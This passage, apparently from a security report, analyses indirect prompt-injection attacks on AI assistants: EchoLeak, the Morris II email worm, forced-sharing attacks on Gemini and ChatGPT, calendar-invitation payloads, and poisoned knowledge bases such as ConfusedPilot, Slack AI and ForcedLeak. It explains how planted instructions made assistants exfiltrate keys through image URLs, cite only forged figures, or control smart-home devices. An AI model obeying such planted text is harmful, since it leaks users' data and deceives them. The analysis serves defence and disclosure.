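Accounts also differ on whether the instructions were invisible. Reddy and Gujral refer several times to "hidden instructions", but they also say the instructions were disguised as normal business content. Ravia's account supports the second description. It says the wording got past the classifier by addressing the human recipient, and it mentions no invisible text, tiny type or special characters. The instructions were hidden only in the sense that the employee had no reason to read them before Copilot did. A filter that removes invisible text would have removed nothing from the email Ravia describes.

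### Severity and repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix to its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June.

Microsoft's catalogue entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST rates it 7.5 (high). Both scores assume that the attacker needs no privileges and no interaction from the user, and both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also judged that the harm could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but NIST's score includes neither effect.

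There is no known case of criminals using EchoLeak. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, and on 14 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but doesn't say how the company checked. A victim would have had little to notice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence, because the company ran both Copilot and the Teams service that would have passed the data on.

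### An email that copies itself onward

A stored email can also spread from one mailbox to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed this in a laboratory more than a year before EchoLeak became public. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Theirs, named Morris II after the first internet worm (released in 1988), consisted of text that email assistants copied into the messages they wrote.

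The hostile email contains text that gets the model to obey (j), an instruction to copy the whole text into the output (r) and a malicious task (m), such as listing private details found in other emails. If p is the result of that task, then the model G has to turn an input containing j, r and m into an output that contains them again:

G(… j, r, m …) → … j, r, m, p …

The output can then compromise another assistant in the same way. For example, an attacker emails Alice, and her assistant stores the message in its searchable collection. When Bob later writes to Alice about something similar, her assistant searches for earlier correspondence to help it draft a reply, and the search returns the attacker's email. The model writes an ordinary answer but adds Alice's private details and a copy of the hostile text. When Bob receives the reply, his assistant stores it too.

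EchoLeak sends data to the attacker, but with the worm, the email program sets who receives the reply, so Alice's details go to Bob instead. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam, propaganda or phishing links.

For the original experiment, in March 2024, the researchers built an email assistant and gave it 50 real emails from a researcher's academic account. They tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, and found that when the assistant passed more emails to the model, the search was more likely to include the hostile one, but the model was less likely to obey it. When Gemini Pro received 5 to 15 emails, the search included the hostile one only 5–10% of the time, but the model then always copied it and leaked data. With 35 to 50 emails, the search included it at least 65% of the time, but the model copied it and leaked data no more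 than 30% of the time. The worm spread best between these ranges, where the researchers estimated one new infection for every two to five emails received.

They also built a version that needed no mailbox search. They altered an image attached to an advertisement so that an assistant running on LLaVA, a small open model, marked the email for forwarding instead of treating it as spam. This version could spread as soon as the email arrived, with no later message needed.

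In January 2025 Cohen and colleagues revised the paper and used a larger set of emails, from the collapsed energy company Enron. They built a collection for each of 20 employees, with 100 messages plus the hostile one, which began with the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron. They then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write new emails, expand drafts and reply to messages, with 1,000 trials of each. When the model received 20 emails as context, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts both leaked data and copied the hostile text. The attack succeeded less often when the model wrote emails from only a subject line, because the subjects didn't mention Enron and the search returned the hostile message less often.

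The 20% figure probably overstates how quickly such a worm would spread through real mailboxes. Twenty emails were a fifth of each employee's collection but would be only a thousandth of a 20,000-message mailbox, where the hostile email would have to outrank far more messages. The email's opening also favoured the attacker. In a separate test of the search alone, an email that opened with general greetings came back much less often than one that opened with the Enron paragraph.

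The models copied the text more reliably than the search found it. The researchers passed the text through chains of 20 employees, assuming each time that the search had found it. The models copied it and leaked data more than 90% of the time until the 11th step, after which the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the last step. In a test that collected only email addresses, Gemini 1.5 Flash got between 26% and 37% of them wrong, often by making up an address from someone's name.

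Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who reads the draft can see the leaked details. An attacker might make the copied instructions invisible, but the private data would still be visible. The worm therefore needs an assistant that sends replies without review, or a user who doesn't read them. The original paper called the attack zero-click because the assistant processed and answered mail automatically, so the label doesn't fit a product that waits for the user to press "send".

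The copying also makes the worm easier to detect. The researchers built a detector that compares each draft with the emails in the model's context and warns the user when they are too similar. It caught every worm in the main test and gave a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to vary the copied text.

All the models in these experiments are now outdated. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. This is evidence that the method was not specific to the models in the first experiment, but it does not show whether the attack works on current ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the work as proof of feasibility, not as a worm observed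 on public email systems.

The abstract of Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), a later conference version, reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection in five emails, 20 infections would take about 100 emails, each to a different person whose assistant stores incoming mail and uses it to write replies. A worm would spread much more slowly where few correspondents have such an assistant.

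## Documents placed in a user's account without consent

On a service such as Google Drive, another account holder can make a document appear in a user's storage by sharing it with them. People expect email from strangers, but they tend to think of their file storage as holding only their own and their colleagues' work. If an assistant searches everything its user has permission to read, an attacker can deliver a payload just by sharing a document.

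### How a shared file comes within reach

Forced sharing works in five steps:

1. The attacker writes a document in their own account and includes instructions for an AI assistant.
2. The attacker gives the victim's account permission to read it. The victim doesn't have to accept, and may not get a notification.
3. The file service adds the document to the victim's "shared with me" list, or to the set of files that a search on the victim's behalf covers (the search scope).
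4. The victim asks the assistant a question. The assistant searches with the victim's permissions and may pick up the document.
5. The model reads the instructions and may carry them out with whatever access the victim has given the assistant.

Access control doesn't stop forced sharing, because it only determines who may read a file. A well-built assistant searches only the files its user may read, so it won't show an employee another department's payroll. But a file's owner decides who may read it, so an outside attacker can add a file to that set at any time by sharing it with the user. Ordinary permissions don't protect the user here, because they only protect a file's owner from unwanted readers. Permission checks also don't determine whether the assistant may follow instructions in a file.

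The theft that follows is another case of the confused deputy. It can also pass every access check, because the victim is allowed to read both the attacker's document and the confidential files.

An attacker can also keep editing a document after sharing it, which isn't possible with an email that has already arrived. They can revise the document after a failed attempt, or make a harmless one hostile weeks later.

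Reports often conflate forced sharing with attacks in which the victim uploads a hostile file to a chatbot or opens it. An upload attack requires persuading someone to choose the file, but the model is then certain to read it. Forced sharing requires no persuasion, but the model reads the document only if a search returns it. The attacks' labels are little help in telling the two apart. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the security company Zenity calls its upload attack on ChatGPT "0click", while Radware calls a similar one "one-click". Radware's label seems more accurate, since the victim has to upload the attacker's file.

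### The idea appears with Google Bard

The security researcher Johann Rehberger raised the possibility of forced sharing in 2023, just after Google gave its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. In *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he pointed out that people can receive emails and Google Docs without their consent. An attacker could "force-share" a document, and its instructions could take effect when the victim searched for it or worked with it in Bard.

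His demonstration covered only part of this. The user chatted with Bard and then brought the hostile document into the conversation. The document was disguised as a notice from a legal department and had Bard copy the first 20 words of the chat into the address of an image. When the browser automatically loaded the image, it leaked those words but no file from the user's Drive.

Google's content security policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from Google's domains. Google also lets its users run small programs on those domains, so Rehberger wrote one that saved the text it received in his own document. EchoLeak later exploited the same kind of gap in Microsoft's policy.

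Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix on 19 October, after he asked for an update. The policy hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that Google had started to filter out addresses containing data. His test showed that a document could make Bard leak a chat. The claim that an attacker could deliver such a document without the user's consent was plausible but had not been demonstrated.

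### One file changes the answer about another

A year later, in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) of the security company HiddenLayer tested whether a shared file could affect an assistant without the user asking for that file. For their first test, they put instructions in the speaker notes of a Google Slides presentation. When the user opened the file, Gemini's side panel summarised it automatically, and the summary was a five-line poem based on the lyrics of an 80s pop song. This wasn't forced sharing, because the user had opened the file, but the attacker didn't have to wait for the user to request a summary.

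The researchers then noticed that instructions planted in Slides sometimes also affected Gemini's answers in the Google Drive side panel. To find out why, they put two documents in one Drive account: a rant about bananas and a randomly named file containing instructions. When they asked for a summary of the banana document, Gemini returned the output that the instructions in the other file specified. Gemini in Drive evidently worked like a RAG system and could give the model text from files the user hadn't asked about.

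The injection did not work at first when Martin and Yeung tested it across two accounts. They shared the hostile file, titled "Chopin", with an account that held nothing about bananas, and again asked Gemini for the banana document. Gemini answered that there wasn't one but offered to summarise the shared file, so its search did cover documents that other people had shared. The injection worked after the researchers added a document about bananas and renamed a document to match the request. A file's name therefore seems to have mattered a good deal to whether Gemini used it, but this would hardly hinder an attacker, who can choose the name.

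In these tests, the attacker controlled the answer, but no data left the account. The researchers had already used similar instructions in an email to make Gemini display a false password warning. Google marked the reports "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

That decision is easier to defend for Slides than for Drive. A user who summarizes a strange presentation may well get a strange summary, but at least knows which file it came from. In Drive, a user can ask about one document and get text planted in another, with nothing to show where it came from. Google has since changed its public position, and its help page on prompt injection now lists malicious content shared with a user as a route of attack. The page says that Gemini may warn the user, leave out the malicious content or decline to answer. The 2024 tests no longer show how Gemini behaves, but they supplied the evidence that Rehberger's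 argument had lacked.

### Taking keys from a connected drive

By mid-2025 ChatGPT could search its users' files through connectors to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. In August, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity showed how a document could turn that search against the user.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with a payload in tiny white text. When the user asks ChatGPT to summarise the document, the payload makes it instead search the user's Google Drive for API keys (secret strings that programs use to log in to online services) and put them in the address of an image. The attacker writes the payload as a plea from a developer with a deadline, because ChatGPT was less likely to handle sensitive information without a good reason.

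The theft failed at first because OpenAI checked each image address before the ChatGPT page loaded it, and rejected the researchers' server. But the check accepted addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, where any customer can store an image and log every request for it. The researchers moved their image there, and the keys appeared in the log. OpenAI's check had the same weakness as Google's policy for Bard.

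Accounts differ on how the document reached ChatGPT. Zenity says that the victim uploads it, and that an insider might make this more likely by sending colleagues long, trustworthy-looking files in the hope that someone asks ChatGPT about one. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document into the victim's Drive was enough, and that a request to summarise "my last meeting with Sam" could then trigger the attack.

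The Decoder's version would be true forced sharing, but it also requires ChatGPT's search to return the attacker's document when the user asks about Sam. HiddenLayer's results make this plausible, and an attacker could title the document "Meeting with Sam". The upload version still has better evidence, because Zenity describes it step by step.

The Decoder adds that the attack could take only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but even a short API key may give access to an entire system. OpenAI quickly patched the flaw Zenity demonstrated, though The Decoder notes that the underlying method remained possible.

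### Searching a whole company's files

GeminiJack, which the security company Noma made public on 8 December 2025, fits the definition of forced sharing more closely. It targeted Gemini Enterprise, a Google product that lets employees search their organisation's mail, calendars and documents. The organisation chooses in advance which of these sources to include, and the system can then draw on them for every question.

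In Noma's example, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the attacker shares a Google Doc about budgets "without notification". When an employee later asks Gemini to show the company's budgets, the search returns the attacker's document along with genuine ones. Gemini follows the instructions in the attacker's document and looks for further material, such as anything containing "confidential", "salary" or "API key". The employee gets the budget information and sees nothing wrong.

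An image in the answer sends the stolen search results to the attacker, as in EchoLeak. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* gives the example of a search for emails from the sales department.

EchoLeak could take only what Copilot already had in its context, but GeminiJack's payload started its own searches. The employee's question had to be close to the planted document's topic but did not affect what the attacker could take.

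Noma says the trap could catch "any employee" who made such a search. If Gemini Enterprise respected file permissions, this must mean any employee with whom the attacker had shared the document. That is a small limitation, because an attacker can share one document with many people. Noma's video of a successful theft shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* and SC Media say that Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, while SecurityWeek says May. Google confirmed in August that it had received the report, and had completed the fix by November. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma had described the findings accurately.

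It is less clear what Google fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google changed how the product works with its retrieval and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related search service that had shared the flaw. Noma wrote that the fix addresses the core confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know how the design had changed. Noma therefore probably couldn't be sure that Google had fixed the core problem and not just blocked the path its researchers had used.

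### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation works the same way as a shared document. The attacker writes the event's title and description, and the victim's calendar may list the event before the victim has replied. If an assistant then reads out the week's appointments, it also reads the attacker's text.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used such invitations to attack Google's Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant on their own accounts. They needed only the victim's email address. In most of the tests, they wrote the payload into an event's title and then, as the victim, asked Gemini about upcoming events. They call this a "1/2-click attack" because the victim has to ask, but people already check their meetings several times a day. According to the project's website, the payload also works from an email's subject line or the title of a shared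 Google Doc, so an assistant that only lists file names may already have read the payload.

Gemini had a safeguard that should have limited the damage. A central model, the orchestrator, handed tasks to separate agents for the calendar, smart-home devices and phone apps. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's context was private, so a hostile event read by the calendar agent couldn't directly start the smart-home agent.

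But the calendar agent had to report the events, including the attacker's title, to the orchestrator. The researchers wrote titles that told Gemini to wait until the user typed an everyday word such as "thanks". When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the appointments, the orchestrator started the home agent and opened the windows or switched on the boiler. The safeguard allowed this because it only restricted which component could start another, regardless of whose text the orchestrator was following.

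On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. The researchers used this to make a phone join a Zoom call and stream video of the user. They also made the phone visit a web page that recorded its internet address, which gives a rough location. In another test, they used two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the second made it open that address when the user next said "thanks". This sent six meeting titles to the researchers' server.

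Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. They scored each threat's harm by its worst aspect (financial, operational, safety or privacy) and estimated its likelihood separately. They then rated each threat again, assuming Google had adopted their proposed defences, including user confirmations and limits on how many agents one request can start.

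| Threat | Rating without the defences | Rating with them |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
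| Disinformation through Gemini's saved memory | Low | Very low |

The paper states that 73% of the threats rate high or worse, but its list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. It describes experiments for 11 of the 14 threats. It bases its claims about phishing and the worm on related experiments, and its claim about disinformation on earlier work on attacking Gemini's memory.

The likelihood score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time that an attacker needs, and for what the user has to do. Higher marks mean an easier attack. On the paper's description, most of the threats score

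(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

just above the 2.4 at which "very likely" begins. None of the six marks measures how often Gemini obeyed the payload. The score shows that the attack is cheap and easy to attempt, which is a useful thing to know, but "very likely" is a misleading name for it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* says of the Zoom attack that the payload becomes active when the user asks about the calendar, but that this isn't guaranteed.

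The lower ratings are also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, which Nassi and colleagues made without testing their defences. They judged that an attacker facing all the defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs, inside knowledge of the defences and several months to prepare. This gives a score of 7/6, or 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If the attacker could prepare in under a month, the score would be 1.33, "moderately likely", and all six threats now rated medium would become high.

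The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google says it responded by requiring the user's approval for risky operations, removing suspicious links and adding classifiers to detect injected instructions. It then reran the original prompts, with many variations, to test the fixes. The researchers had filmed the techniques working in Google's own products, although Google calls them "theoretical" in its statement.

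### A new calendar attack in 2026

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another calendar attack on Gemini. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions hidden in plain text in the event's description, and they have no effect until the user asks Gemini about their schedule. According to SC Media's *Google Gemini flaw allowed meeting data exposure*, Gemini then follows the instructions to summarise the user's meetings, create a new event and store the summary in its description. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that this bypassed Calendar's privacy controls and exposed the private meetings to the attacker. Google has since patched the flaw.

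The attack exfiltrated data through the calendar itself. It used no link, so removing suspicious links, one of Google's fixes from 2025, would not stop it. Requiring the user's approval before Gemini created the event might have, but SecurityWeek reports the attack needed no user interaction, so apparently no approval was required.

The attack also weakens Nassi and colleagues' estimate that a successful attacker would need months of work and a cluster of GPUs. SecurityWeek calls the payload "simple", and TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) attributes the theft to careful wording alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Google's defences may not have been the ones Nassi and colleagues had in mind.

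### Who may add to a calendar or a file list

Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the known-senders option and defined known senders as people in the same company domain, people in the user's contacts and people the user has interacted with before.

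According to Chrome Unboxed, the default at the time was to show invitations from everyone. Nassi and colleagues thought most accounts still had this setting in 2025, because few people know it carries a risk.

The default has apparently become stricter since then, though perhaps not for everyone. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page that the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, says Google Calendar now automatically adds events only from people the user has interacted with before. *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations*, from Zeeg, another scheduling company, says the stricter setting is the default for "some users". Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains that an organisation's administrator can choose a default but users can override it, so some employees' calendars may still accept events from strangers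 automatically even if their company has picked the strict option.

Calendly warns that under the strict setting, a user may have to confirm a new client's appointment before it appears in the calendar, which is a nuisance for anyone whose job is to meet new people. Nassi and colleagues note that some people may also avoid the setting because Google tells users it may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. But Brown University's *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* warns that going back to "From everyone" lets scammers put fake events straight into a calendar.

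Even the strict setting leaves two gaps. First, an unknown sender's invitation still arrives as an email, so an assistant that reads the mailbox can read the payload there. Second, some attackers are known senders. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a spouse or boss who wants to find out where the victim is, and a former friend who wants to open the victim's windows. A stranger might also become a known sender by first getting a reply to a harmless message.

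Stopping employees from sending documents to outsiders protects the company's own files, but it doesn't prevent forced sharing, which brings in an outsider's file. Preventing that requires a rule about which incoming files may enter an employee's list or the assistant's search scope. Refusing all incoming files would also block the contracts, drafts and spreadsheets that clients and suppliers share every day.

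Google's help page advises users to be cautious with shared content from unknown senders, "like files in Drive". This is reasonable advice for someone about to open a file, but it is little help against GeminiJack, where the employee never chose the document and may not have known it was there.

A less disruptive rule would work like the calendar's. The employee could open a shared file at once, but the assistant would not search it until the employee had accepted it. The employee would have to accept a client's new contract before asking the assistant about it, and someone who accepted every file out of habit would get little protection.

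## Who can write to a knowledge base, and how long a planted passage lasts

An attacker who sends an email or shares a document has to pick a recipient, but one who plants text in a knowledge base only has to find a channel that feeds outsiders' writing into it. The victim is whoever later asks a matching question. Companies open these channels on purpose, for example by letting a support assistant search old tickets so that it can help with faults the manual leaves out.

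### Who writes and who checks

Besides product reviews and support tickets, Ahmed and colleagues list public FAQ pages and indexed web pages as ways in. Workplace chat, wikis and suppliers' files can carry an attacker's text in the same way. Every company sets its own rules, but these are typical:

| Source | Who may write | Who checks | When the text becomes searchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Anyone who can use the support form or email the help desk | Nobody before storage; support staff read the ticket later | On saving, or at the next scheduled update |
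| Product reviews | Customers, or anyone with an account | Moderators or filters, for spam and abuse | At the first update after moderation |
| Public chat channels | Any member of the workspace | Nobody before posting | Usually soon after posting |
| Wiki pages | Employees and contractors; on a public wiki, anyone | Other editors, after the change | At the first update after the edit |
| Supplier files | The supplier | The employee who receives the file, for prices and terms | When someone uploads the file or a shared folder updates |
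| Crawled web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can comment there | Nobody at the company that runs the index | At the next crawl |

Most of these checks are not designed to catch instructions to a model. A moderator who removes insults and adverts has little reason to remove a polite sentence about how to answer a question. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the attacker may also make the instructions invisible to human reviewers. As with a shared document, an attacker can also add instructions to a web page after someone has checked it.

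Researchers have paid far more attention to planting text than to keeping it out. Xu and colleagues surveyed work published up to April 2026 and found that 42 of 64 papers on attacks start with the stored collection, while only 4 of 56 papers on defences protect it. Two of those four help only after the harm is done, by tracing a bad answer back to the passage behind it. The survey counts each paper once, under its main contribution, so the real imbalance may be somewhat smaller.

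### One passage, many readers

A planted passage keeps working without further effort from the attacker. The number of times it enters a context is roughly

questions per day × share of questions that retrieve it × days in the index.

Suppose, with invented figures, that employees ask a company's assistant 2,000 questions a day and the assistant retrieves the planted passage for 0.5% of them. The passage then enters the model's context 10 times a day, or 300 times in a month. If the model follows it one time in ten, about 30 answers that month go wrong, perhaps for 30 different people.

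How long the passage lasts depends on how soon someone notices it and how long it then takes to remove every copy. The assistant searches an index, not the original files, so deleting a ticket or a web page has no effect until the software updates the index. If the company in the example rebuilds its index once a week, the passage could enter up to 70 more contexts after someone deletes the original. A cache may keep the passage, or an answer based on it, even longer. People also paste answers into their own documents, and an agent with a memory can store what it has read, as in the MemGhost attack.

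A planted passage may go unnoticed for a long time, because the person who asks the question sees an answer and may never look at the passage. The attacker may have planted it months earlier. Ahmed and colleagues add that models often treat retrieved text as reliable just because it comes from the system's own search.

The attacker doesn't have to know the exact questions in advance either. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that target a broad range of future questions or try to extract records the attacker doesn't yet know about. Only two of the defence papers cover attacks this broad, and their defences protect private data, so neither would stop a planted passage from misleading people.

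### A false statement or an instruction

Planted text can make a model repeat a false statement (knowledge corruption) or follow an instruction (injection). PoisonedRAG is a knowledge corruption attack that plants passages to change the answer to a chosen question.

For example, a shop might give refunds for 30 days and have a support assistant that answers customers from its policy page and old tickets. An attacker could file a ticket stating that the shop gives refunds for 90 days, then file another that gives the correct 30 days but adds that anyone answering a refund question should first ask for the customer's bank password.

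A fact check compares the claims in each ticket with the policy page, so it can detect the conflict between 90 days and 30 and leave that ticket out. But it may well accept the other ticket, because its only factual claim is correct and a request for a password is neither true nor false. To reject that ticket, the software would have to recognise that a customer is giving the assistant instructions without the authority to do so.

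The fact check can also miss the false refund period if the policy page doesn't mention refunds, or if the attacker plants enough copies to outnumber the genuine source. A detector that looks only for instructions would miss the 90-day ticket, because the ticket doesn't contain any. Xu and colleagues list separate tools for these two problems. RAGShield checks numerical claims across sources and over time, and Instruct-Detector looks for embedded instructions.

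Some statements can also be read as instructions. For example, "This page replaces all earlier policies" describes a page, but a model may treat it as an instruction to ignore every other page.

### ConfusedPilot: one added sentence

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested such a sentence on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their attacker is an employee who can save a file where colleagues and Copilot can read it, but needs no access to the victim's other documents. In their example, a saleswoman, Eve, wants an executive, Bob, to believe that jacket sales in one region have collapsed.

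A fake sales report was not enough, because when Bob asked about the sales, Copilot presented both the fake and genuine figures, with a link to each report. He would probably have noticed the contradiction and asked about Eve's document.

Eve then added a sentence in which she claimed that her report took precedence over all others and that Copilot should cite nothing else. Copilot now gave only her figures. The sentence had the same effect at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

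When Eve added a request to leave out the citation for privacy reasons, Copilot gave the false figures without a source. Marking the report as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer the question, so Bob couldn't get the genuine figures either.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that Copilot sometimes has to follow instructions in retrieved text, as when an employee asks it to summarise a report in the way a stored tutorial explains. A rule that the model must ignore every instruction in retrieved text would stop these attacks, but it would also prevent Copilot from doing what the employee asked.

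The researchers also measured how quickly the attacks took effect. They put between 100 and 500 genuine documents on a topic into SharePoint, added 1% or 10% as many hostile ones, and repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed. With one hostile document among 100 genuine ones, the claim of precedence worked after 74 seconds. The slowest case took 712 seconds, for the attack that made Copilot refuse to answer, with 50 hostile documents among 500 genuine ones.

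RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to the time Copilot needs to index and retrieve more documents, but this can't be the whole explanation. With one hostile document among 100, the request to omit the citation took 213 seconds, nearly three times as long as the claim of precedence, although the indexing work should have been about the same. The figures are enough to estimate roughly how soon such an attack could start working in 2024, but not to infer much about Copilot's index. The paper doesn't report how often the attacks failed.

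### What survives deletion

According to the paper, a "phantom" document can affect answers after its author has deleted it. To answer quickly and save computing power, Copilot searched stored copies of documents, which it updated periodically. After Eve deleted the fake report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds. If she removed the false text but kept the file, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. Copilot still linked to the deleted report, but the link was dead, so Bob couldn't use it to find out who had written the report.

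At the 10 contexts a day in the earlier example, a delay of 74 seconds adds less than 0.01 of a context on average. The delay would matter mostly to an attacker who knows when the victim will ask and wants to remove the evidence right afterwards.

False information can last much longer if people reuse it. Suppose Bob copies Eve's false figures from Copilot's answer into his own report. Copilot may retrieve his report for someone else long after Eve has deleted hers. Faster indexing wouldn't help, because Bob's report is a genuine file by a trusted colleague. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. Their experiments showed that two of the attacks could work in sequence, but did not measure how far false figures would spread through a company.

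These timings are for Copilot as it was in 2024. The study also assumed an attacker inside the company, but EchoLeak showed the following year that the attacker doesn't have to be an insider.

### Slack AI: a public message and a private key

Also in August 2024, the security company PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which showed that a message in a public Slack channel could change an answer that Slack AI drew from a private one. Slack AI, an assistant for workplace chat, searched the private channels that the user belonged to and every public channel, including those the user had never joined.

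In the demonstration, a user keeps an API key in a message in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members. The attacker posts a message there instructing Slack AI to respond to a request for the key with an error and a link for logging in again, and to put the key in the link's address. When the user asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both messages and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker receives the key if the user clicks the link.

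The attacker never gets into the private channel and doesn't have to know the key. However, Willison (2024) explains in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that the data leaves only when the user clicks.

Slack AI was supposed to cite every message behind an answer. In this case it cited only the user's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, a planted message made Slack AI add a phishing link when the user asked about a manager's messages, but this time it cited the attacker's channel. Users therefore couldn't rely on the citations, though two demonstrations are too few to show how often they failed.

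PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because any member of a workspace can search its public channels, and called this "intended behavior". Slack's reply explained why Slack AI could read the attacker's message, but not why the message could control what happened to a private key.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) wrote that someone with an account in the workspace could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the company did not directly confirm that the patch addressed PromptArmor's report, but the dates leave little doubt that it did.

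From 14 August an attacker may no longer have needed a Slack account, because Slack AI could also draw on uploaded files and connected drives unless an administrator restricted this. PromptArmor thought the attack was highly likely to work if an unsuspecting employee downloaded a malicious PDF and then uploaded it to Slack. But PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, and Slack's owner, Salesforce, did not answer when SC Media asked about this route.

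### Forms and tickets in 2025 and 2026

Later research showed that outsiders could plant instructions without an account, through a company's public web forms. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. It affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, which saves the details that potential customers enter in a web form as sales leads. Instructions that an attacker entered in the form could make the agent leak customer data when it processed the lead. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma had told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July and that the flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

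Salesforce told the news site Salesforce Ben that its patches stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. This blocked one exfiltration channel, but an agent may have others. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another attack on Agentforce, through a public lead form that anyone could fill in without logging in. Instructions entered in the form made the agent send lead data by email.

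OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) credits Capsule Security with this discovery and a similar one in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Text in a SharePoint form could trigger actions connected to the Copilot Studio agent and send customer data to the attacker's email address. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the Microsoft flaw, which has a severity score of 7.5, as CVE-2026-21520. Both companies have patched their products.

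The attacker's text doesn't have to be retrieved by a similarity search if an agent processes every new form, and support tickets can work the same way. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, demonstrated this with Jira Service Management, a help-desk product from Atlassian. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer processes it with an AI model connected through Atlassian's Model Context Protocol server. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, fetches internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

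The attack needs no suspicious link or outside server, because the ticket both delivers the malicious instructions and carries the stolen data out. Waizel and colleagues made a video of the demonstration but give no success rate. Their employer, Cato Networks, sells controls for this kind of AI use. Atlassian warns customers that AI models connected to its products in this way are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

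Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that would spread one ticket's effects through a company. The attacker takes over a supplier's or partner's email account and submits a feature request. When a product manager uses an AI tool to reply, the tool adds a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake internal page. An engineer follows the link the next day and malware infects their computer. That last step would need another weakness, which they don't specify. Even if it failed, deleting the original ticket would leave the comments in place, and the company would have to remove them from every open issue.

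### When permissions on retrieved passages help

Xu and colleagues class permission checks on retrieved passages as a defence of confidentiality. As with shared files, these checks withhold text that the user isn't allowed to read. In a knowledge base, they also limit who a planted passage can affect, since text in one team's private folder can mislead only that team.

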